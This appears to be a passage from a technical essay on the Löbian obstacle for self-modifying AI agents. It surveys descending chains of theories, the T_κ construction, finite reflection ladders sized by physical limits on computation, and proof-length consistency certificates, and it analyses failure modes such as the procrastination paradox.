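If ZF is consistent, as almost everyone assumes, PA can decode any particular n and confirm that it does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Dₙ therefore satisfies its own condition and vouches for Dₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent. The argument that ruled out the simple version therefore fails at step 3.

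Logicians already knew of chains like this one. Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, built an endless chain of consistent theories that vouch for one another in this way, and the version that Łełyk and Walsh give uses almost the same condition about ZF. Their proof of consistency also works for Herreshoff's systems. The first part takes place inside ZF:

1. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction.
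2. The condition fails for n, so the extra axioms of Dₙ have no effect, and Dₙ proves the same theorems as PA.
3. The condition holds for every smaller number. So Dₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA+1, Dₙ₋₂ to PA+2, and so on up to D₀, which is equivalent to PA+n.
4. ZF proves that every system on the ordinary ladder above PA is consistent, because it can define the set of whole numbers and show that all the axioms are true of it. So D₀ is consistent.

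ZF thus proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then D₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if D₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. Now suppose that D₀ is inconsistent. ZF can check the proof of the contradiction, so ZF proves that D₀ is inconsistent and hence that ZF itself is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent, contrary to our assumption. So D₀ is consistent.

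If D₀ is consistent, so is every later system in the chain. Suppose D₁ were inconsistent. D₀ could prove this by checking the derivation of a contradiction in D₁. But D₀ also proves that D₁ is consistent, so D₀ would be inconsistent too. The same reasoning applies to D₁ and D₂, and to each later pair.

### A false theorem about ZF

Herreshoff's systems are consistent, but each proves that ZF is inconsistent. We can see why by adding the axiom "ZF is consistent" to each Dₙ and calling the result Eₙ. The condition about ZF now holds for every n, so Eₙ vouches for Dₙ₊₁, and PA can prove this for all n.

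Eₙ also proves that Eₙ₊₁ is consistent. If Eₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, then Dₙ₊₁ would prove that ZF is inconsistent. Eₙ vouches for Dₙ₊₁, so ZF really would be inconsistent, which contradicts the added axiom. PA therefore proves that each Eₙ proves the next one consistent, and the theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay rules this out for consistent theories. So Eₙ is inconsistent, which means Dₙ refutes the added axiom.

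Dₙ is thus consistent but unsound, like PA*. It also vouches for Dₙ₊₁, although Dₙ₊₁ proves the same falsehood.

This could lead an agent to act badly. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed at some point. Each day it presses the button unless it can prove that the button will be pressed later. It reasons that if it waits today, tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it waits. The same reasoning applies every day, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

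The original argument concerns an agent that trusts its own system completely, but it only requires trust in the successor's system, so it also applies to Herreshoff's chain. The agent in D₀ relies on D₁, the agent in D₁ relies on D₂, and each has a valid proof that some later agent will press the button, so each leaves the button to a successor. An agent using ZFC avoids this mistake because the Löbian obstacle blocks the proof. It cannot justify leaving the button, so it presses it.

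A cleverer condition would not remove the defect. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that no program can list an endless chain of theories in which the first is sound and each vouches for the next. Their proof only requires the vouching to cover statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, …", where the rest is a finite calculation. This requirement cannot be weakened to the simpler form "for every x there is a y such that …", because there is then an endless chain whose theories prove no false statements of that form. Łełyk and Walsh find chains whose vouching goes further, but each theory describes the next by a formula that no program can evaluate in general. These chains are of little use to an agent that reads its successor's source code, because it has an ordinary program to describe.

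### An endless chain of true theories

An agent with a simple enough goal does not need full vouching. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a chain of theories developed with Paul Christiano. The chain keeps the condition, stated for ZFC, but replaces the soundness schema with a single sentence. Each theory is PA plus the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then the next theory is consistent".

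The proof that these theories are consistent is much like the one for Herreshoff's systems. But here, their consistency also implies that they are sound. The only axiom each theory adds to PA is that the next theory is consistent if the condition holds, and this axiom is true because the next theory is consistent.

An agent that knows the next theory is consistent can trust its proofs of statements of the form "every number passes this test", if a program can carry out the test on any given number. If the next theory proved such a statement and the statement were false, some number would fail the test. The theory could also prove that this number fails, by reproducing the test's computation, so it would be inconsistent.

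Some safety goals have this form. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", which assumes that a program could in principle compute whether the world still exists at any given time. The goal is then that the world passes this test at every time. "The button gets pressed eventually" does not have this form, because no finite period without a press refutes it. The agent therefore can't justify procrastinating and presses the button.

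Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that compare total rewards, if later rewards count for less and the largest possible total is finite. To show that a new plan is at least as good as the default, the agent shows that at every step, the new plan's rewards so far plus the most it could still earn are at least the default's rewards so far. If the rewards are computable, checking each step is a finite calculation.

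Each successor still loses some theorems, because its predecessor proves that it is consistent and it can't prove this itself. But the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals never rise along the chain, and ordinals cannot descend forever, so from some point on they stay the same. By this measure, successors after that point lose no strength.

### One system with an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also contains a construction by Fallenstein in which parent and child use the same system. It adds a new symbol κ (kappa) to the language of T. The symbol stands for some whole number, but the axioms do not say which. The system T_κ consists of T and, for each formula φ(x), the axiom

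if κ > 0, then for every x, if T_κ proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

T_κ almost vouches for itself, but each use of the axiom requires κ > 0 and lowers κ by one. If φ does not mention κ, the axiom reduces to "if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ, then φ".

If T is sound, all the axioms of T_κ are true whichever number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because they apply only when κ > 0. Now suppose all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then every theorem of T_κ is also true when κ is n. Let κ be n + 1, and suppose T_κ proves φ. The axiom requires φ to be true with κ − 1 in place of κ. Since κ − 1 is n, φ must be true when κ is n, which we already know because φ is a theorem. So the axioms are also true when κ is n + 1. The argument works because a proof is only a string of symbols, so whether T_κ proves φ does not depend on the value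 of κ.

An agent that uses T_κ aims to keep things safe for κ more steps. Suppose a parent at time t must prove that there will be no accident from t through t + κ, and it wants to hand control to a child at t + 1. The child will act only if T_κ proves that there will be no accident from t + 1 through t + 1 + κ.

If κ > 0, the parent can use the child's proof with κ − 1 in place of κ. The child starts one time step later, which exactly offsets the lower κ, so the parent concludes that there will be no accident from time t + 1 through time t + κ. It checks time t directly, which covers the rest of the period. If κ is 0, the period is only time t, which the parent has already checked. The parent can therefore approve the child, and by the same argument the child can approve a child of its own.

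An outside observer who believes that T is sound can conclude that there will never be an accident, since the agent's theorem "no accident for κ more steps" is true for every value of κ. The agent cannot draw this conclusion in T_κ, because its axioms treat κ as one particular number.

It is hard to say what κ means to the agent. Nothing in the chemical plant corresponds to it, and the designer does not choose its value. In effect, the agent is at an unknown height on the ordinary ladder and reasons in a way that would be correct at any height. This shows that the construction works, but it gives the agent little reason to accept the axioms.

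T_κ also helps less with memory than with planning. On Saturday, the agent finds "opening valve 3 is safe" on its list of theorems proved in T_κ. It can conclude only that opening the valve is safe if κ > 0, and it can't rule out κ = 0. When the parent approved a child, the κ = 0 case concerned only the present moment, which the parent could check for itself. But the agent needs the record because it hasn't checked whether opening the valve now is safe.

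### Reflection and copies

Herreshoff's chain and T_κ both meet the first of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's four requirements, indefinitely tiling trust, but neither meets the requirement about quantified belief. If Dₙ₊₁ proves φ(x) for every number x, then Dₙ can conclude that φ(x) holds for every x, and T_κ supports a similar step with κ lowered by one. To meet the requirement, a system would have to take this step for its own proofs, without dropping to a weaker system or lowering κ, which Weaver showed to be impossible.

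They do not provide reflective trust either. An agent that starts in D₀ and reads its own code moves to D₁, then to D₂ and so on, much as the earlier agent retreated from PA+2 to PA. It can keep moving forever without reaching a program that it can endorse while running it. An agent that uses T_κ can keep using it, but can endorse its prover's results only if κ > 0 and only with κ lowered by one.

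Naturalistic trust also fails. Suppose an agent reasoning in D₅ finds two automated theorem provers, one that uses D₅ and one that uses D₆. The agent can accept a lemma from the D₆ prover without seeing the proof, but not from the D₅ prover, even though that prover uses the same system as the agent.

Visser's contrast between ascending and descending hierarchies fits this result. We build an ascending hierarchy, such as T+1, T+2 and T+3, by reflecting on a system we already accept. In a descending one, each theory assumes that the next is reliable, and there is no last theory to support the rest. The mathematician who accepted a theorem from an endless line of advisors was in a similar position, except that her line of advisors ran back into the past and this chain of theories runs into the future.

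## Second position: a guarantee that outlasts any physical process

Only an agent that might have endlessly many successors needs an endless chain of theories. If physics limits how many steps an agent can ever take, a long enough finite chain is enough. The programmer picks a whole number N larger than the number of times the agent could modify itself, and starts the agent in T+N. Each successor still uses a theory one level lower, but the agent can't modify itself enough times to reach the lowest level.

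If T is sound, every level of this ladder is sound too, so no agent on it ever proves a falsehood such as the inconsistency of ZF. The first agent can also approve all its descendants at once. It reasons in T+N, so it can infer the truth of anything T+(N − 1) proves, and T+(N − 1) contains every level below it and therefore proves everything that any later agent can prove.

The agent can descend without rewriting its code by running one program with a counter. The program reasons in T+k when the counter is at k, and subtracts one from the counter at each step. This is close to T_κ, except that the agent can read the counter and so knows that it has not yet reached zero.

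### How many steps physics allows

Leaving its code unchanged is an action that an agent must justify, so it may use up levels without ever rewriting itself. The worst case is an agent that uses one level every Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the scale at which gravitational and quantum effects become equally important. *The Observer World* (2026) divides the age of the universe, 4.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, by the Planck time and gets about 7.98 × 10⁶⁰. If the agent had started at the Big Bang with N = 10⁶¹, it would still have about 2 × 10⁶⁰ levels left.

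This figure is the number of generations in a single line of descent. The total number of agents doesn't matter, because a parent can build any number of children one level below itself. A more cautious programmer could still allow one level for every operation that any computer anywhere could have performed.

Lloyd estimated that number in *Computational capacity of the universe*. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin had proved that a physical system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Dividing the energy among many processors slows each one in proportion, so the total rate stays the same. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter whose light has had time to reach us. For a universe of age t and roughly the same density as ours, the total number of operations comes to about (t/t_P)², where t_P is the Planck time. The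 exponent is 2 rather than 1 because more matter comes into view as the universe ages.

The result is at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits, or on 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can store information too. Lloyd ignored small factors, and *The Observer World* gives about 10¹²¹ operations. For comparison, Lloyd's deliberately high estimate is that all the computers built by about 2001 had performed roughly 2 × 10³¹ operations.

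The estimate is the same whether or not the universe as a whole is infinite. *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound for Complexity, Quantum Information* points out that regions unable to influence one another cannot take part in the same computation.

Katz and Kotler (2026) calculated a far larger number in *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation* by counting classical operations instead of quantum ones. They imagined a processor in every Planck-sized volume of space, performing one operation per Planck time since the Big Bang. The processors that could have affected a result on Earth today would have performed about 2⁸⁰⁶ operations, or 4 × 10²⁴². If each operation also takes a direct input from every earlier one that could have reached it, counting those inputs brings the total to about 2¹⁶⁰⁹, or 2 × 10⁴⁸⁴.

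All these figures concern the past, but an agent needs enough levels for its future. The number Lloyd's formula gives grows with time, so it sets no final limit. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, derived a final limit from the accelerating expansion of the universe. Distant matter eventually recedes too fast for anyone here to reach it, which leaves a finite supply of energy, about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules by their estimate. The expansion also produces faint radiation that keeps every computer above a certain temperature, and processing a bit at that temperature takes a minimum amount of energy. Dividing the supply by this minimum gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the whole future.

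These limits are less certain than the precise figures suggest. Krauss and Starkman assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating and that processing information always loses energy, though reversible computation can in principle avoid that loss. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) described quantum systems whose clock speed can be arbitrarily high relative to their energy, and argued that a limit on speed needs further assumptions, such as limits on how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel.

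### A large N costs very little

The programmer can deal with most of this uncertainty by choosing a much larger N. T has multiplication, so even 10¹⁰⁰⁰ can be written in it as a product of a thousand tens, whereas the notation 0′, 0′′, 0′′′ and so on would need more marks than the universe has room for. In binary, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ takes 3,322 digits, and squaring it only doubles the digit count. Each soundness axiom includes the number of the level it covers, so the axioms of T+10¹⁰⁰⁰ are only slightly longer than those of T+7.

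The agent can also delay choosing N by starting in T+ω. It then picks N when it builds its first successor, and can use the best physics available at that time. Starting in T+(ω·2) lets it choose twice. It first drops to T+(ω + n) for some n, and after n more steps it reaches T+ω, where it can pick a new number based on what it has learned.

The agent also loses little mathematics on the way down. If T is PA, T+1 is enough to prove the hydra theorem and Goodstein's theorem, so every agent above the bottom level can prove both.

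For an agent that only wants to build successors, I see no practical difference between a ladder of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ levels and an endless one.

### Records tagged by level

Any finite hierarchy of theories has a strongest one. Suppose an agent in T+k proves φ using T+k's own strongest axioms, then deletes the proof and keeps the record. The agent knows from the record that T+k proves φ, but T+k does not prove that everything it proves is true, so the agent cannot conclude φ. Raising N makes k larger but does not solve this problem.

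An obvious repair is for the proof checker to tag each theorem with the highest level whose axioms its proof uses. An agent in T+k can then use any record with a tag below k. The proof that opening valve 3 is safe probably needs only arithmetic and the description of the plant, so its tag is 0, and every agent above the bottom level can rely on it. On a short ladder, agents soon reach the bottom level and can no longer use the record, but with N = 10⁶¹ it stays usable for longer than the plant will exist.

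A result derived from two records takes the higher of their tags. Suppose an old record contains φ with tag 4, and a new one contains "if φ then χ" with tag 9. Joining the two deleted proofs would give a proof of χ in T+9, so the agent may add χ to the list with tag 9. T can prove by induction on the length of the list that this rule is correct: if every earlier entry is a theorem of the system its tag names, so is the new entry. But an agent in T+9 cannot use χ, and neither can any of its successors, although all of them down to T+5 can still use φ. If a lemma's tag is needlessly high, agents at or below that level therefore cannot use anything derived from it until someone finds a proof at a lower level.

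The agent could instead recover φ from its record before using it, though this uses more levels. This step needs the soundness schema for T+4, which belongs to T+5, so anything the agent derives from φ in this way gets a tag of at least 5. A lemma that relies on that result in the same way gets a tag of at least 6, and so on. The tags rise while the agent's own level falls. If the tags start at 0, the level starts at N, and each changes by one per step, they meet after N/2 steps, so this method still works if N is more than twice the number of steps the agent can take.

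*Naturalistic trust among AIs* uses a similar number to explain the flaw in the endless line of thesis advisors. There the number counts how many times one must put "it is provable that" in front of a theorem, while the strength of the system stays the same. A theorem prover that relies on another prover's display showing 1584 must itself show at least 1585. Someone who follows the line back 1585 advisors will therefore find the one who proved the theorem. Level tags also guarantee a real proof at the end of the trail, because whole numbers cannot decrease forever. In both cases the agent needs the number itself. An agent on the finite ladder cannot use a record marked only "proved at some level".

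Tags do not help with theorems that depend on the agent's highest axioms, including its approval of its immediate successor. If the agent proves on Friday that Saturday's agent will act safely, Saturday's agent cannot use the record of that proof. An agent that tries to endorse the program it is running must also keep retreating, as on Herreshoff's chain. The T+N proposal therefore lets the agent use almost all of its stored theorems but does not give it reflective trust.

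### Do infinite worlds matter?

The mathematician with the endless line of advisors lives in a world whose past has no beginning. Fallenstein, who told the parable, guessed that Yudkowsky would dismiss it for this reason, since infinite worlds cause many other problems, such as utilities that do not converge. Yudkowsky had joked about such problems with the tag "#infiniteworldproblems". In one joke, people own a Porsche for every natural number, but at each time t they have to trade Porsche number t for a BMW.

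Fallenstein agreed that our world is probably finite, but argued that a rule of trust must also work in infinite worlds, because ordinary mathematics can describe them. The advisors' story would become a proof of 0 = 1 in a system that has the soundness schema for its own proofs.

Fallenstein's reply does apply to a short-lived agent, if the agent has this rule. The proof of the contradiction is a finite string, and Löb's argument doesn't depend on time. An agent that runs for a week could find the proof on its first day and then prove that opening any valve is safe.

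Restricting the rule to bounded time doesn't help either. Suppose the agent trusts its own proofs only for sentences of the form "there will be no accident before step 10⁶¹". Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately, so the agent's system would prove every sentence of this form, including one about a plan that causes an accident at step 3. The agent's provability predicate still covers proofs of every length, and limiting proof length is a different proposal.

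The reply doesn't work against T+N, because no level of the ladder contains the soundness schema for itself. If advisors on the ladder each rely on someone at a lower level, the line has at most N + 1 members, and the last one has to prove the theorem. A commenter under Fallenstein's post makes the related point that a line of advisors is harmless if the first outputs only theorems with real proofs and each later one trusts the one before. The trouble arises when an agent must trust its successors for an unbounded number of generations. The T+N proposal drops that requirement, and if the physical limits are even roughly right, no actual agent will need it.

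### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also trust its successors too much. In Herreshoff's endless chain of agents, each one can prove that a later one will press the button, so none of them presses it. Fallenstein and Soares stress that the paradox needs only an agent that does not care when the button gets pressed and that trusts its successor's reasoning enough, regardless of the details of formal proof.

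A finite ladder produces a milder version. Suppose the agent starts in T+7 on day 1, drops one level a day, and stays in T from day 8 on. Suppose also that T's description of the hardware implies the agent will keep running.

1. On day 8 the agent would wait only if T proved that a later agent will press the button. All later agents follow the same rule in the same system, so T would have to prove that they will never find such a proof. That amounts to T proving its own consistency, which it cannot do. So the agent presses the button.
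2. On day 7 the agent reasons in T+1, which proves that T is consistent. It can therefore prove that the button will get pressed on day 8, and it waits.
3. The agents of days 1 to 6 can prove the same thing, so they wait too.

The agent presses the button on the first day that it has no levels of trust left. For N = 7, the delay is a week. For N = 10⁶¹, it is about seventeen billion years at one level per Planck time, and far longer at one level per day. The programmer chose N so that the agent would stop running before it used up its levels, and therefore before it would have pressed the button. The agent is then mistaken about physics, since T wrongly implies that it will run for long enough, but the large N lets this mistake do harm.

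Less trust gives a better result here, because an agent with no ladder would have pressed the button on day 1. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

A known deadline removes the problem. Suppose the goal is for someone to press the button by Friday. Friday's agent can't leave the job to a later day, so it presses the button. Thursday's agent is one level higher and can prove that Friday's agent will do this, so it may wait. Wednesday's agent may wait for the same reason. Each agent that waits relies on a true theorem, and the button gets pressed in time.

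The agent has to know when it will run out of time, not just that it will. Suppose it knows that its hardware will fail some day and has the same evidence every morning about when. If that evidence justified waiting on one day, it would justify waiting on every day, including the last. The physical limits on computation do set a deadline, but it is billions of years away, which is no use to someone who needs a valve closed. The goal needs its own deadline, or a reward that shrinks with delay, so that waiting is worse than pressing the button now.

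Agents can sometimes trust successors that use the same system, without any ladder. In *a simple model of the loebstacle*, a sequence of agents all reason in PA, and each can quit or continue. Continuing is better unless a later agent "explodes", which none will do. Each agent tries to prove claims about its options in a fixed order and acts on the first one it proves.

Suppose PA proves that every agent first searches for a proof that continuing leads to the best outcome. If PA also proved that all the agents continue, each agent's first search would succeed, and they would all continue. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that they all continue, then they all continue". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they all continue, and they do. But an agent that has to consider quitting first will quit, because PA cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent and that a later agent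 will explode as a result. This self-trust depends on the order in which the agents search for proofs, whereas an agent in T+N can trust the levels below it regardless of the order.

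## The same position in terms of proof length

The finite ladder works because an agent can take only a limited number of steps. A second version of the idea uses the limit on how many symbols an agent can write. A contradiction in T can mislead the agent only if the agent can write out a proof of it, so contradictions whose shortest proofs would fill the universe may not matter. The agent needs to know only that T has no proof of a contradiction short enough for the agent to write out.

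For a whole number n, the finite consistency statement Con_T(n) is the claim that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. A consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, but it does prove Con_T(n) for every particular n, because only finitely many strings have at most n symbols and a proof can check each one. The length of such a proof grows exponentially with n. If proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, an agent with room for 10³⁰ symbols can write out every string of up to about 90 digits. Con_T(n) is therefore useful only if T has much shorter proofs of it.

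The length of a proof here is its total number of symbols. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the number of lines is a poor measure, because a proof "only three lines long" could have a first line that would not fit on any computer. Numbers appear in binary, so the sentence Con_T(n) has only about log n symbols, however long its proof is.

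### Upper and lower bounds

Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that, for some ε greater than 0, every proof of Con_T(n) in T has at least n^ε symbols. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2017) gives the conditions: T must be consistent, contain a certain weak arithmetic, and have axioms that a program can recognise in polynomial time, i.e. in at most some fixed power of the input length in steps.

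Friedman also asked whether T has proofs of Con_T(n) whose length is polynomial in n. In 1986 Pudlák proved that it does if T has finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences of the objects it describes. The result also covers PA and ZF, whose infinitely many axioms follow a few patterns.

Pudlák's method uses partial truth definitions. Arithmetic has no formula for truth in general, but for each n it has a formula Tr_n that picks out the true sentences of at most n symbols. Each line of an n-symbol proof has at most n symbols, so Tr_n applies to every line. T can prove that all axioms of at most n symbols are true in this sense and that the rules of inference preserve this truth. Every line of an n-symbol proof is therefore true, and since 0 = 1 is not true, no n-symbol proof ends in 0 = 1.

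The formula Tr_n gets longer as n grows, so each n requires a separate proof in T, and these proofs do not combine into a single proof that T is consistent. The hard part was estimating the lengths of the proofs carefully enough to show that they grow only polynomially.

In 1987 Pudlák sharpened both bounds for proofs that may use one extra rule, which allows a step from "some number has property φ" to "c has property φ", where c is a new name. With this rule, the lower bound is n/(log n)², up to a constant factor, and the upper bound is proportional to n. Pudlák states the linear upper bound for theories with finitely many axioms, while Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, states it for the usual theories of arithmetic. An agent that wants to be sure the linear bound applies can reason in ACA₀, which has finitely many axioms, instead of PA.

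### Gödel's theorem with a length limit

Friedman's lower bound comes from a version of Gödel's second theorem that accounts for proof length. Let g(n) be the number of symbols T needs to verify that a given n-symbol proof is correct. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence R that T proves equivalent to "R has no proof of at most n symbols".

1. Suppose R has a proof of at most n symbols. With about g(n) more symbols, T can check that proof and conclude that R has a proof of at most n symbols. But R is equivalent to the opposite. So T has a contradiction of roughly n + g(n) symbols.
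2. T can carry out step 1 for an unspecified proof. This takes a fixed number of symbols, plus a few times log n to write the number n where it occurs. So T has a short proof of "if Con_T(n + g(n)), then R has no proof of at most n symbols". The second half is equivalent to R.
3. Now suppose T proves Con_T(n + g(n)) in slightly fewer than n symbols, which leaves room for the short proof from step 2. Together they make a proof of R of at most n symbols.
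4. By step 1, T then has a contradiction of roughly n + g(n) symbols.

A consistent T therefore needs at least about n symbols to prove Con_T(n + g(n)). The more efficiently T can check its own proofs, the higher this lower bound is for a given Con_T(m). If checking a proof takes n² symbols, proving Con_T(m) takes at least about √m symbols. If checking takes a number of symbols proportional to n, the lower bound is proportional to m.

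### What 10³⁰ symbols can certify

Suppose an agent can write 10³⁰ symbols. The constants in Pudlák's 1987 bounds depend on the details of T and its proof rules, but assume they are all 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. The upper bound then implies that the agent can certify T up to n = 10³⁰. The lower bound implies that it cannot get past the n for which n/(log n)² is 10³⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁴. So the agent can certify T up to the length of the longest proof it could write, to within a few powers of ten.

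This is much better than 90 digits, but still far from the physical limits on computation. A proof in T of Con_T(10¹²⁰) would need more than 10¹¹⁴ symbols. Polynomial proof length alone would not guarantee much either, because if the shortest proofs had n¹⁰ symbols, the agent could certify T only up to n = 1000.

For a single stored theorem, the certificate saves no length, because a certificate for all proofs of up to n symbols is about as long as one such proof. It may still save time, because the agent can construct the certificate by a known recipe but would have to search for the lost proof. With many theorems, the certificate saves a lot of length. Suppose the agent has a million records, each of a theorem whose deleted proof had 10¹⁰ symbols. Rewriting all the proofs would take 10¹⁶ symbols. One certificate covers them all, and even if the constant is 1000, it takes only 10¹³ symbols.

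The records have to include the length of each proof. When the agent derives a new theorem from stored ones, it adds up the lengths of all the proofs involved. It needs to count each proof only once, because a proof can use an earlier line any number of times.

### Consistency and truth

Suppose a record shows that φ has a proof of k symbols, and the agent has certified Con_T(n) for some n > k. What the agent can conclude about φ depends on φ's form.

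Suppose φ has the form "every number passes this test". If some number m failed, T could prove this by writing out the computation in, say, l symbols. Adding that to the deleted proof of φ would give a contradiction of slightly more than k + l symbols. So Con_T(n) guarantees to the agent that m passes whenever k + l is safely below n. For example, suppose φ says that the plant's controller responds correctly to every possible reading from its sensors, where a reading has 100 binary digits. There are about 10³⁰ readings, too many to test. If the deleted proof had 10⁸ symbols and writing out the test of one reading takes 10⁶, then Con_T(2 × 10⁸) guarantees a correct response to every reading. The argument gives no guarantee for numbers so large that the test would not fit in the remaining n − k symbols.

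If φ is the claim that some program eventually stops, Con_T(n) cannot rule out that φ is a false theorem of T, however large n is. For example, the theory PA* is consistent but proves a false claim of this kind, that PA has a proof of 0 = 1. Because PA* is consistent, Con_PA*(n) is true for every n, and PA* proves it for every n.

The proof behind the certificate gives the agent more than Con_T(n). Before reaching its conclusion about 0 = 1, the proof establishes that every line of every proof of at most n symbols is true in the sense of Tr_n. For any particular φ of at most n symbols, T can also prove that φ is true in this sense if and only if φ. So T can derive φ, whatever its form, from a record that φ has a proof of at most n symbols. On Saturday the agent can open valve 3 while reasoning only in T, without the old proof. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because T proves the implication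 separately for each length limit, not for all proofs at once.

An agent that reasoned in PA* could do the same and would recover its false theorems along with the true ones. Even with the certificate, a stored theorem is only as reliable as a freshly proved one.

### Passing control to a successor

The same method lets a parent approve a child that reasons in the same system rather than a weaker one. If the child acts only on proofs in T of at most n symbols, the parent can use a certificate for n to show that all these proofs have true conclusions.

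The child can then approve a child of its own, but only with a proof of at most n symbols, which must include a certificate. If a certificate for length m takes 10m symbols, the grandchild is limited to proofs of n/10 symbols. A limit of 10³⁰ symbols falls to 10¹⁰ after twenty generations. The certificate needed grows instead when an agent deletes a certificate and keeps only a record of it, because trusting the record takes a certificate ten times as long.

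Whether the limit has to shrink therefore depends on the constant. It would not have to if certificates for length n took at most n symbols, and Pudlák's lower bound does not rule this out. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) encounters the same question in studying programs that search for proofs about one another. It reports that whether Con_T(n) has a proof of about n symbols is an open question for the version of PA it uses.

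### A short axiom of self-trust

A designer might try to avoid long proofs by making self-trust an axiom. Let U be T plus the axiom "U has no contradiction of at most N symbols", where N is 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The diagonal lemma allows the axiom to refer to U. The axiom looks harmless, since it concerns only finitely many strings, and N is far larger than the length of any proof the agent could write. It is also short when N is written in binary.

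But U now has a one-line proof of Con_U(N), and the four-step argument above applies to U. Suppose the axiom and the routine steps together take 20,000 symbols, and set n to 20,000. Since n + g(n) is much smaller than N, the consistency statement used in step 3 follows from the axiom. So U has a contradiction of roughly n + g(n) symbols, and from it U proves that every possible action is safe. If g(n) is n², the contradiction is about 4 × 10⁸ symbols long, which the agent can easily write.

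Choosing a larger N doesn't help, because the length of the contradiction depends on the length of the axiom, and a larger N makes the axiom longer. The designer could choose N below 4 × 10⁸, where this argument no longer applies, but then the axiom would cover only a tiny fraction of the proofs the agent can write.

The figure depends on g. If checking an n-symbol proof took n¹⁶ symbols, the contradiction would have about 7 × 10⁶⁸ symbols, which is still far below N but more than this particular agent could write.

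### Certificates from a stronger system

T+1 proves that T is consistent, so it can prove Con_T(n) by substituting n into that general statement, which adds about log n symbols. Certifying T up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ therefore takes a fixed proof and a few thousand digits. Pudlák observes that this gives a roundabout proof of Gödel's second theorem. If T proved its own consistency, it would also prove Con_T(n) in about log n symbols, which Friedman's lower bound rules out.

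The short certificate covers only proofs in T, so an agent in T+1 still needs the ladder. But the length limit allows a gentler ladder. Let T′ be T plus the axiom Con_T(N). If T is consistent, it already proves this axiom, although the proof would be far too long to write. So T′ has the same theorems as T, but some of its proofs are shorter. Adding Con_T′(N) to T′ gives the next step, and so on. An agent that steps down this ladder never loses a theorem, although some proofs become too long for it.

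The axioms can also be stronger than consistency statements. "Every sentence of at most 1,000 symbols that T proves in at most N symbols is true" is a short axiom, because it needs only the formula Tr₁₀₀₀. T proves this as well, since it proves each of the finitely many sentences involved. An agent one level up can use the axiom to recover any short theorem from its list without writing a long certificate. Each of these axioms is about the system below, which avoids the problem with U, whose axiom also covered proofs that used the axiom itself.

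### Contradictions too long to reach

A system can be inconsistent and still be safe for an agent with limited memory. Rohit Parikh described such theories in 1971. They add to PA a predicate for "feasible" numbers, with axioms along these lines: 0 is feasible; if x is feasible, so is x + 1; and some enormous number θ is not feasible. The induction axioms of PA do not apply to the new predicate, since otherwise one could prove in a few lines that every number is feasible.

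This theory is inconsistent, because one can start at 0 and apply the second axiom θ times. There are shorter ways to reach θ, but Parikh showed that if θ is large enough compared with n, no proof of at most n symbols reaches the contradiction. For such θ, any sentence of ordinary arithmetic with a proof that short in the theory is already a theorem of PA. An agent that could not write more than n symbols would therefore derive only true sentences of arithmetic from it, if PA is sound.

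So it can be enough for a system to stay free of contradiction for longer than any agent could run. U was supposed to be such a system, but its axiom about its own proofs provides a shortcut to a contradiction. Parikh's axioms do not mention proofs, so they don't provide this shortcut, but they also give the agent no new way to use its list of stored theorems. The assurance that short proofs are reliable comes from Parikh's theorem, which is proved about the theory from outside it.

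### Löb's theorem for short proofs

An agent that trusts only short proofs still runs into Löb's theorem if it wants one general rule. Critch's version concerns a family of statements p(k), one for each number k, such as "plan k is safe". Suppose the system proves, as a single theorem, that for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) holds. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. An agent that trusts short proofs in this way will conclude that all plans with large enough numbers are safe, including the disastrous ones.

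The theorem requires a system that can represent computable functions, write the number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations. There must also be a function E such that if a statement has a proof of at most k symbols, the system can prove this fact in at most E(k) symbols. Finally, f(k) must eventually outgrow E(c log k) for every constant c.

This last condition is easy to meet. Critch expects E to be roughly linear for real theorem provers, in which case f(k) can be as small as (log k)². For plan number 10³⁰, the agent would then trust only proofs shorter than 10,000 symbols. The certificates built from partial truth definitions avoid the problem because T proves each one separately, with a proof that gets longer as the limit grows.

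Critch assumed these properties of the proof system. Duclaux and colleagues proved what they needed for a specific system, PA with two extra constants, and checked the whole argument in Lean. Their bound on E is a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument applies E only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and (log k)¹⁶ is smaller than k when k is large enough. Proving the bound took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean.

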